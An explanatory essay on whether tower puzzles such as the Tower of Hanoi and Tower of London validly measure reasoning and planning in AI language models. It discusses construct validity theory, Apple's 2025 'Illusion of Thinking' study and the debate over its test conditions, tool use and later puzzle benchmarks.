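# Do puzzle tests measure reasoning and planning in AI? Construct validity and the evidence from tower tasks

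## Tower puzzles and what it means for a test to be valid

A tower task is a puzzle in which the solver moves disks or balls one at a time between pegs until they reach a goal arrangement. Psychologists use these puzzles to measure planning in children, healthy adults and patients with brain damage. AI researchers now use them to measure reasoning in language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models built for reasoning fail completely on the best-known tower task once it has enough disks. To interpret that failure, we need to understand the puzzle and the theory psychologists use to decide what a test score means.

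### The Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. It has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, where N is the puzzle size. All the disks start on one peg, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top, and must end on another peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time, take only the top disk of a stack, and never put a disk on a smaller one.

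Call the starting peg A, the spare peg B and the goal peg C. The largest disk can go from A to C only when nothing lies on top of it and C is empty, so at that moment all the smaller disks must be sitting on B. The shortest solution therefore carries N − 1 disks from A to B, moves the largest disk from A to C, and carries the N − 1 disks from B to C. Carrying N − 1 disks is the same puzzle one size down, because the largest disk lies underneath and never gets in the way. If T(N) stands for the minimum number of moves, then

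T(N) = 2 × T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Adding 1 to both sides shows that T(N) + 1 doubles with every extra disk, starting from 2, so T(N) = 2^N − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

With three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3 (largest), the seven moves are:

1. Disk 1 from A to C
2. Disk 2 from A to B
3. Disk 1 from C to B
4. Disk 3 from A to C
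5. Disk 1 from B to A
6. Disk 2 from B to C
7. Disk 1 from A to C

At move 3, the smallest disk is already on C, the peg where it must finish, but the correct move takes it off. This is a goal-subgoal conflict, and a solver who only makes moves that look like progress will choose the wrong move there.

The moves in the list also follow a pattern. Disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered turn and always goes round the pegs in the same direction, from A to C to B and back to A when N is odd, and the other way when N is even. On every even-numbered turn, only one legal move leaves disk 1 where it is. Anyone who knows this can solve a tower of any height without looking ahead.

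### The Tower of London

Tim Shallice, a psychologist at University College London, developed the Tower of London in 1982 to study planning problems in patients with frontal lobe damage, according to *Tower of London Task (ToL)*, a page by Millisecond, which sells psychological testing software. He replaced the disks with three balls of equal size and different colours, and the equal pegs with pegs of different heights, which hold up to three, two and one balls. The solver still moves one ball at a time, always from the top of a peg. The peg heights limit the moves, so there is no size rule to remember.

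The Tower of London also changes the problems. In the standard Tower of Hanoi, the solver always moves a full stack from one peg to another. The obvious way to make it harder is to add a disk, which roughly doubles the number of moves needed, but the same procedure works at every size. In the Tower of London, the balls and pegs stay the same and the examiner varies the start and goal arrangements. Shallice graded the resulting problems from easy to hard by their minimum number of moves, and memorizing the moves for one problem is little help with the next.

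Testers usually want the shortest solution. *Differential Patterns of Planning Impairments in Parkinson's Disease* used a touch-screen version that displayed the minimum number of moves and told people to solve each problem in exactly that many. In Millisecond's version, a person gets up to three attempts at each of twelve problems and loses a point for each failed attempt. The software also records the time before the first move, as a measure of planning speed, and the time from the first move to the solution, as a measure of execution.

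### Problem spaces and planning

Both puzzles can be mapped completely. The map, which psychologists call the problem space, consists of every possible arrangement of the pieces (the states), every legal move between them, and a goal. In *Graph Theory of Tower Tasks*, Hinz (2011) treats this map as a graph, with a point for each state and a line for each move. A solution is a path through the graph, so a researcher can trace a person's moves and see where they left the shortest route.

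The Tower of Hanoi with N disks has 3^N states, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the disks on a peg must be stacked in order of size. That makes 27 states for three disks and 59,049 for ten. However many disks there are, the solver has only three legal moves at each step, or two when all the disks are on one peg. The Tower of London has only 36 states, because there are six ways to distribute the balls over the pegs and six orders of the colours. Any state can be the start and any other the goal, which gives 1,260 problems.

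Planning here means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. A strategy is a rule or procedure for choosing moves, and it may need little or no planning. Cycling the smallest disk, for example, needs none. Execution is carrying out a known procedure step by step without error. Working memory is the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information during a task. Someone who thinks four moves ahead uses it to keep track of where each ball would be after those moves. Two people can make the same seven moves using very different combinations of planning, strategy, execution and working memory.

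People may also plan at different times. Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues (2025), in *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, fitted two statistical models to the sequences of moves people made on a tower task. In one model, people plan the whole solution before the first move, and in the other they plan in pieces as they go. The plan-first model fitted better for people aged 14 and over, and the plan-as-you-go model for children aged 4 to 8. If that is right, the time before the first move, a common index of planning, misses much of a young child's planning. Brancaccio and colleagues warn that different ways of scoring the Tower of London may not measure the same thing. More than forty years after Shallice introduced the test, they still consider it an open question what exactly it measures.

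### Construct validity

Nobody can observe planning ability directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the ability that testers think it measures. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), deals with cases where no single outside measure is good enough to check a test against.

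In their made-up example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The tester concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Further studies then find that the scores correlate .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. These results support anxiety as the explanation and count against ambition. A case for validity needs both convergent evidence, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs.

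Validity on this account is a matter of degree. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, because the square of the correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common. A lower than expected correlation between two tests of supposedly the same ability is harder to interpret, because either test may be flawed, or the two may not measure a single ability.

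Besides correlations, Cronbach and Meehl recommend studying how people arrive at their answers. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score is not clear evidence of weak mathematics. They add that if coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. They also mention a puzzle test of planning, the maze test of the psychologist Stanley Porteus. Patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on the maze but not on conventional verbal tests, so Porteus argued that the maze was the better measure of "planfulness".

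Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who takes the test and under what conditions. Researchers have to study whether a score means the same thing in a new group. Messick was writing about people, but if the point holds for them, it should apply even more strongly to language models. Even if a tower task had an excellent record in humans, researchers would need new evidence before interpreting a model's score the same way.

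A test can leave out important parts of the construct. It can also let in confounds, which are things other than the intended ability that raise or lower the score. Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make poor readers' scores too low, and a comprehension passage that some pupils already know well makes those pupils' scores too high. Both problems could plausibly affect language models too. Having to write out hundreds of moves without a mistake might lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to planning. The Tower of Hanoi is also a stock example in programming courses, so a model's training text may well include the solution, which could raise its score.

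What counts as irrelevant is debatable. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a confound in a test of mathematical knowledge but a legitimate part of a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct. Similarly, if reasoning includes following a long procedure accurately, a model that makes an error at move 400 of a tower task has shown a weakness in reasoning. If reasoning means finding the procedure, the error is a failure of execution and confounds the score. More data alone will not settle this disagreement. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when two people mean different things by "aggressiveness", the same evidence can persuade one that a test measures it and the other that it does not.

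### Language models as test-takers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and the tokens in that chain are called thinking tokens. The output budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce in one response. A model given the Tower of Hanoi as a text problem reads the rules and the starting position and, in the simplest version of the test, writes out the full list of moves for a program to check. The shortest solution for ten disks takes 1,023 moves.

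AI researchers have begun to apply the psychologists' standards to their own tests, called benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, of which 18.5 per cent targeted reasoning. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and when they defined what they were measuring, the definition was contested in nearly half of cases. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult to produce. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to test such side skills separately, to allow retries so that a formatting error is not counted as a failure at the task, and to check the software that extracts the answers.

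*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes back to convergent and discriminant evidence and treats a model's capability as a construct in the psychologists' sense. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate to some degree, and the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others. A puzzle that measures planning should meet the same standard.

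In the Apple study, accuracy falls to about zero beyond some puzzle size. The dispute is over whether this collapse reveals a limit in the models' ability to reason and plan, or comes from something else that large puzzles require, such as a very long answer, heavy use of memory, or flawless execution of a procedure the model has already learned.

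## The view that the failures show a limit in reasoning

Some researchers think the collapse shows a limit in the models' reasoning. They hold that reasoning models do well on problems that resemble their training text, which can look like reasoning when the puzzles are small. A solver that understood the rules should keep succeeding as a puzzle grows if the rules stay the same, so they take the collapse as a sign that the models rely on resemblance. *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Iman Mirzadeh, one of its two lead authors, was blunter in a message that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted in the June 2025 essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. Judging from the thoughts the models write down, Mirzadeh said, "their process is not logical and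 intelligent".

### Why Apple used puzzles

Most tests of reasoning models use mathematics problems, and the Apple team began with them too. They compared models with and without thinking, allowing both the same number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The thinking models scored higher on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and by a wider margin on the 2025 exam.

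That pattern may arise because thinking helps more on harder problems, or because the newer exam had less chance to leak into the training text, so models could not rely on memory. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier. The models did worse on it, so leakage probably explains some of the difference. Because the exam questions are fixed, researchers cannot decide between the two explanations by making the same problem slightly harder.

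Puzzles allow exactly that. The experimenter can raise N one step at a time, the solver needs no knowledge beyond the stated rules, and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues chose four:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, with N disks.
- **Checker Jumping.** N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with one empty square between the colours, and must swap sides. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour.
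- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, or three in the larger puzzles. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** N lettered blocks start in two stacks and must end in a single stack that alternates between blocks from each.

### How the test worked

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared matched pairs of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. For tests that measured only accuracy, they added OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort and a smaller model derived from R1. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 also includes a pair of Qwen models.

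Each prompt gave the rules, a small worked example and the required answer format. It included an instruction to list every move, both in the final answer and for each candidate solution the model considered while thinking. The models worked without tools, and each made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens.

A program extracted each list of moves, and a simulator played it out from the starting position, checking each move against the rules. An attempt failed if it contained any illegal move, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. The team analysed only answers in the requested format, which deals with the formatting confound that Bean and colleagues warn about. After criticism of the first version, they dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

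### Three regimes and a collapse

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better, and the gap widened as N grew. On large puzzles, every model in the study scored zero, though the thinking models reached larger sizes before failing. The pattern held when the team gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens, letting the ordinary models make more attempts and counting a success if any attempt worked.

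The exact threshold differs from model to model, but the puzzles differ far more:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves | From about 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves | Around 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Grows roughly in line with N | By 30 blocks |

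DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its eight-disk towers and none with nine disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. As Marcus reads the Apple charts, it was right less than 80 per cent of the time at seven disks and almost never at eight, and o3-mini at high effort was no better. In Blocks World, R1 solved 44.1 per cent of the four-block puzzles and did not fail completely until the puzzles had 30 blocks.

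Zero successes in 25 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 per cent, so one such result proves little. Repeated zeros at successive puzzle sizes, across several models and four puzzles, are much harder to attribute to chance.

The team also used the simulator to check every candidate solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones. In one two-disk tower, it found the solution and then repeated it six times before answering. On medium puzzles, the right answer tended to come late, after wrong attempts. With eight or more disks, almost none of the candidates were right at any stage.

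In one transcript, Claude failed a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, which takes five moves, so the length of the answer does not explain the failure. Claude rejected legal moves as violations of the rule about agents, then missed a real violation in its own solution and declared the solution correct. This is only one example, but Claude seems to have had trouble applying the rule, which is consistent with the collapse at three pairs.

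Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not acquired a general ability to solve planning problems. They reject the idea that the models failed because they reached their output limit, since the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the answer and the models think less as the puzzles approach the size at which accuracy collapses. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help either. They also defend the ban on tools. A mathematics teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, which a correct answer from software would not show.

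The analogy works if carrying out the steps by hand is part of what the test is meant to measure. It is less convincing if the test is meant to measure understanding. The team argues that a model could use tools well without understanding, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man produces good Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing what any of it means. But a model that correctly executed 255 moves from a supplied algorithm would also be following a rulebook, so by the same argument, its success would not show understanding either.

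"The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges that its four puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning and may not represent problems that depend on knowledge of the world. The researchers could use most of the models only through a commercial interface, so they could not examine the models' internal workings. Their method also requires problems where a program can check every step, which is not possible for much everyday reasoning.

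Shojaee and colleagues also acknowledge that the models scored above 50 per cent on Hanoi puzzles of about a hundred moves but failed puzzles in the other families that take only ten or twenty. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. That is plausible, but it weakens one reason for using puzzles, which was to escape the influence of training data. If how far a model gets depends on familiarity, its score on any one puzzle reflects both reasoning ability and exposure to similar puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues accept that puzzle size, N, is useful mainly for tracking a model within one puzzle, and not for comparing puzzles.

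### Marcus on training data and reliability

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, considers the models' dependence on familiar material the main point. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize well within the range of their training data but "their generalizations tend to break down outside that distribution". He sees the Apple result as the same weakness in newer models. In an earlier essay, *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he cited evidence that changing the names in a problem could shift results by about 10 per cent, and that performance fell sharply as problems got bigger.

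Marcus also finds it "truly embarrassing" that language models cannot reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi when code for the puzzle is freely available online. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had a program that solved it in 1957, and students on introductory courses routinely write such programs. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, but argues that we build computers to do what people cannot. He says artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, should combine human adaptability with a machine's accuracy.

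Whether a system is dependable enough to run infrastructure matters a great deal, but it is a different question from whether the system can reason. A calculator is dependable but does not reason, and a person who loses their place at move 150 is unreliable but can still plan. The reliability argument therefore gives much more support to Marcus's conclusion that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms than to the claim that they do not reason.

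The training-data argument bears on reasoning, but it needs an independent way to tell which problems are unfamiliar. A seven-disk tower is not obviously more familiar than an eight-disk one. If we call eight disks "outside the distribution" only because models fail there, the explanation is circular. Similarly, Marcus acknowledges in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that when a bigger model does better, outsiders cannot tell whether it improved in general or its developer trained it on that kind of problem.

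Marcus's argument rests partly on a claim of convergent evidence, in the sense used in the previous section. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he cites LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to resist leakage. The models of mid-2025 scored zero on its hard problems. The claim would be stronger if the models that collapse early on puzzles also did worst on these problems, but the scores can't show that because they were all zero.

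### Kambhampati on retrieval and planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who offers a way to test for familiarity, describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. He calls what language models do approximate retrieval, because they rebuild a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database looks up stored text exactly. Language models can answer reasoning problems correctly from memory and pattern-finding. He asks whether they can also do "principled reasoning".

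He proposes separating the two by changing the names of the objects and actions in a planning problem while keeping the rules, legal moves and shortest solution the same. A solver that works from the rules should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered wording should do worse. This test provides an independent check on the training-data argument, which otherwise lacks one.

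*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) applied a similar idea to the Tower of Hanoi, numbering ten disks in random order so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the required number of moves grew, but the study attributes this to an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Memorized solutions were evidently not the only reason models had succeeded on shorter stretches.

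Kambhampati is also wary of calling the text that models write before answering "thinking". According to Marcus, Kambhampati's research shows that these chains of thought do not always correspond to what a model does, and that a chain can look sound but end in a wrong answer. This partly supports the sceptics' case. But if the chains are a poor guide to what a model is doing, Mirzadeh's verdict on the model's process is weaker, because he based it on them. The accuracy figures do not depend on the chains.

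Kambhampati's conclusion is milder than Marcus's. In a message that Marcus quotes, he says that failing to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer" for using the models. He thinks they learn to approximate an algorithm's steps over longer and longer stretches. If so, a later model could solve much taller towers and still have no procedure guaranteed to work at every height.

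### Newer models and other puzzles

In the widest follow-up, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. They kept three of Apple's four, leaving out Blocks World, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, measuring water with jugs, letter-for-digit arithmetic and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions). They graded the puzzles by level, from L1 to L5 or L6, so the results can't be matched directly to Apple's disk counts.

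GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 per cent of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking did worst, and nearly half of its attempts produced no complete, readable answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one model carried over from the Apple study, usually broke down between L1 and L3 on puzzles with many constraints or steps. Average scores across all puzzles fell most steeply between L3 and L4.

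The details are less uniform than the averages:

- On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved L1 and L2. At L4 only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, so GPT-5 Pro failed there despite the best overall score.
- On Boolean satisfiability, most models failed from L3, but GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to L6.
- On Rubik's Cube, only DeepSeek V3.2 solved L6.
- On Sudoku, GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking managed L1, and almost everything else failed.

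Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models depend on "brittle, domain-specific heuristics". The uneven profile fits this conclusion, since a general reasoner might be expected to do about equally well on puzzles of similar difficulty. But nobody has shown that L4 in Sudoku is as hard as L4 in Boolean satisfiability, so some of the unevenness may come from how the difficulty levels were set. In Checker Jumping, the checking program accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so some passes there may be undeserved.

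A deeper problem is that proponents of this view assume in their main test that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop points to pattern matching. Yet they also give a formula that predicts a sudden drop from ordinary slips. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing a puzzle of L moves is about p^L. With p at 99.5 per cent, it would solve 86 per cent of five-disk towers, 28 per cent of eight-disk towers and fewer than 1 per cent of ten-disk towers, although its ability stays the same throughout. We therefore cannot judge whether a model reasons only from how sharply its success rate falls.

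*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) simplifies Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, until length is almost the only difficulty left. Each puzzle has one box in a straight corridor, with the player at one end and the goal at the other. The corridors run from 5 to 100 squares, and the solution is the same move repeated the right number of times. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B each made 32 attempts at every length, with an output limit of 32,768 tokens.

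Performance declined once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and in long corridors all three models failed completely. The answers were far shorter than the output limit, although the models often reached it by repeating the same line of thought. The failure is striking because a person would find the puzzle trivial, but it may not be a failure of planning, since the corridor offers no choice of route and the solver only has to count.

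Monti and colleagues themselves blame mainly miscounting, and a second experiment supports this explanation. They had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in a formal language and pass the description to a conventional planning program, which cannot make an illegal move. Accuracy improved only modestly, so faulty planning was not the main cause of the failures. The planner nearly always ran, with only seven syntax errors in 320 runs, but in many cases the model had described a corridor of the wrong length.

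Ordinary Sokoban requires far more foresight, because one careless push can block a route. Monti and colleagues cite results by Karthik Valmeekam and co-authors showing that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved only about 10 to 12 per cent of such puzzles on its own and about 43 per cent with an external planner. These scores are better evidence of weak planning than the corridor scores, but they come from an older model.

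A search found no published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on Apple's four puzzles without tools. The nearest evidence comes from circuit problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, which it calls Sol and Opus, on problems of increasing depth. At depth 15, without tools, Sol solved ten out of ten and Opus six out of ten. At greater depths, accuracy without tools collapsed. In one comparison it fell to 1 per cent, while a model that could run code reached at least 88 per cent. Collapse without tools therefore also occurs in models Apple did not test, but scores on circuit problems don't show how many disks a current model can handle.

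### Which claims go beyond the models of 2025

The sceptics' case can hold even if later models solve larger puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which date from early 2025. In *Seven replies*, Marcus accepts that bigger models may do better and mentions a report that o3-pro could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. He worries that users could not predict failure at eight disks from success at six, and so have to test every system on every size. GPT-5 Pro's uneven results suggest that this worry still applied to a much stronger model.

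Other claims are about the whole approach. Shojaee and colleagues write of an "inherent compute scaling limit", meaning that extra thinking stops helping beyond some level of difficulty. Utsho and colleagues think larger models and longer chains of thought will not be enough without an explicit way to store states and enforce constraints. Marcus makes the strongest claim, that language models are not a direct route to AGI.

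Claims this broad require failures that a small, steady rate of slips cannot easily explain. Such a rate guarantees that every model will fail at some size, so finding that size for each new model is not enough. The best candidates in the Apple data are the short puzzles, where a model that gets through 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi almost without error goes wrong within 11 moves. If later models still failed on short, unfamiliar puzzles while solving ever taller towers, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit in reasoning than a collapse at ten or twelve disks.

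## The view that the test produced the failures

Critics of the Apple study accept that the models scored zero on large puzzles, but they blame the test conditions. The researchers asked for every move in writing, failed an answer for a single illegal move and allowed no tools. The first version of the study also included some puzzles that have no solution. The critics argue that zeros under those conditions are weak evidence about whether the models can reason.

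### Lawsen's comment

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), dated 10 June, was the most widely shared reply. Its lead author, "C. Opus", is Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4, which wrote most of the text. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker.

The comment's main complaint is that a score of zero doesn't show whether a model was unable to solve a puzzle or chose not to write out the whole solution. A Twitter user who reran the Tower of Hanoi test got an answer that ended, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Apple's scoring would count that as a failure, although the model may have been able to continue.

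This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but it is less clear how many of Apple's failures it explains. If a model simply stops early, the moves it has already listed should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A decision to stop doesn't explain that error, unless the model had already stopped aiming for accuracy when it began the list.

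Opus and Lawsen also object to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. A solver who knows the Hanoi procedure has only one move to consider at each step, so no search is needed. River Crossing takes far fewer moves, roughly 4N by their estimate, but at each crossing the solver has to work out which of several possible boatloads can lead to a solution. A model could therefore make a hundred correct Hanoi moves and still fail a short River Crossing puzzle.

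Shojaee and colleagues reply that this comparison applies to very large puzzles, not to the small ones where the models fail. Three pairs and a boat can be placed on two river banks in at most 128 ways, while eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi have 6,561 arrangements. This is a good reply if the model searches for a solution in both puzzles. But if it recalls a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and has to search only in River Crossing, River Crossing can still be harder despite having fewer arrangements.

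Opus and Lawsen also report that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models that failed to list the moves for 15 disks could write a short program that prints them. They admit that they ran too few trials of the program test for a firm statistical result.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later described his rebuttal as a joke filled with errors and found it "kind of scary" to watch it go viral. RCR Wireless at first attributed the paper to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back* and had to correct the story. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen's account of when he realized he had "messed up". A researcher had told him that people regularly submit papers of about this quality to conferences, so his "obvious satire" looked like ordinary work.

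One of the errors concerned the length of the answers. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence again at every step, and so calculated that models would reach the output limit at about the puzzle size where they collapse. In a second version, published under Lawsen's name alone with a note on Claude's contribution, Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse comes before the limit. In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues still repeated the original formula in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, though they noticed that their own models used fewer tokens than it predicts.

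Marcus dismisses the comment as an "error-ridden joke" and thinks the Apple result stands. Hongsup Shin (2025), who had discussed the comment in a machine-learning journal club as genuine research, published a correction but still thinks the satire worked because it expressed legitimate concerns. Shin's view is stronger. Lawsen's intentions don't affect whether a puzzle has a solution, and Apple did withdraw the impossible ones. But the token argument, which seemed to explain the Hanoi collapse, failed once it was corrected.

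### Chan on drawing general conclusions from puzzles

In criticism reported by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, rejects the choice between real thinking and rote memorization. He argues that people catch a ball using learned rules of thumb rather than by solving the equations of its flight, and that such shortcuts are not a sign of ignorance. Chan regards generalization as an advanced form of memorization, in which a learner starts from individual examples, moves on to superficial strategies and eventually forms broad rules.

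If Chan is right, showing that a model relies on heuristics does not show that it cannot reason. The important question is how many kinds of problems those heuristics can handle, and testing four puzzles reveals little about that. Chan also points out that a model that cannot print the more than 32,000 moves for 15 disks can explain the method and write code that carries it out. He takes this as evidence of a working understanding of the puzzle, even if it differs from the kind Apple tested.

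This argument challenges Apple's conclusion more than its data. Repeated failures on taller towers are good evidence that a model cannot reliably apply one procedure at every size, but much weaker evidence of "fundamental barriers" to reasoning in general.

Later results favour Chan on this point. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* cites OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to go beyond their training data. Yet the leading models in the same study collapsed without tools on deep circuit problems. Models can apparently succeed at research mathematics while failing at long mechanical tasks, so these failures are a poor guide to what they can do elsewhere.

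Chan would rather ask whether a model's strategies work on complex real-world problems. But these raise the same difficulties with leakage and checking that led the Apple team to use puzzles.

### The agentic gap

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), who work at Pfizer but wrote in a personal capacity, object to the ban on tools. They start from Apple's finding that the models did no better when the prompt included the solution algorithm. They argue that a model that has the method and still fails has a problem with execution. People normally use a computer for a long mechanical procedure, but the Apple test made the models write out every step themselves. Khan and colleagues use the term "agentic gap" for the difference between what a model can work out and what a text-only test lets it do.

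They tested this on River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed every non-trivial puzzle they tried, including one with five pairs and a three-person boat. Its output sometimes described a solvable puzzle as "logically impossible".

Both o4-mini and GPT-4o, an ordinary model, solved the five-pair puzzle when they had access to Python. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that examines every arrangement reachable in one move, then those reachable in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

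With 20 pairs and a boat for four, such a search becomes impractical. GPT-4o chose a plausible but faulty method, carried it out in Python and presented an invalid solution. O4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it detected the failure in a simulation and switched to a method that worked. Khan and colleagues call GPT-4o's behaviour first-order agency, meaning the ability to carry out a plan, and o4-mini's second-order agency, which also includes checking and revising the plan.

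They present the 20-pair solution as proof that tools took o4-mini far beyond its earlier limit. But they did not report testing o4-mini on that puzzle without tools, and the 20-pair puzzle is easier than the five-pair one. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave River Crossing to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools, ten times for each combination of pairs and boat size. The model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

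The larger boat removes most of the difficulty. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is across. Each actor always stays with their agent, so the solver never has to check the safety rule.

The five-pair puzzle is therefore the useful comparison, because o4-mini failed it without Python and solved it with Python. The evidence is from individual chat sessions, so it shows that tools can help a model solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail, but not how often they do.

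### Apple's reply on tools

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study how models reason, not just whether the models reach the right answer. Programs that solve these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the training data. A model with a code interpreter could reproduce one from memory, so its success would not show whether it understood the problem or could follow a chain of logical steps. They compare this to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam.

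The exam comparison also shows a weakness in Apple's scoring. A teacher testing whether a student understands integration will usually give credit for the right method and deduct a mark for a slip in the working. Apple's simulator gave no credit to an answer with even one illegal move. A test of understanding needs to score the method and its execution separately.

Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* tests this, though with randomly generated logical formulas instead of Apple's puzzles. Models had to recover each formula term by term from examples. To find the next term, a model first had to cancel out the effect of all the terms it already had. With 127 known terms, the two leading models, Sol and Opus, each found the next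 one in 3 of 100 attempts without tools. With a code interpreter, Sol succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts and Opus in 49 of 50.

So a model can be very bad at doing a long computation by hand and still write a program that does it. Because the formulas were random, the models could not have memorized the answers, although they may well have known the general techniques. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tool use is informative when the model has to work out the code rather than recall it. The circuit problems come closer to meeting that condition than the Tower of Hanoi does.

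A follow-up experiment gives Apple some support. Two small reasoning models solved one step with the interpreter. The researchers left the successful program and its output in the conversation, switched the interpreter off, and asked for the next step. Accuracy was at most 0.4 per cent, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help. A correct program did not help these models unless a computer ran it, just as the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt included the algorithm.

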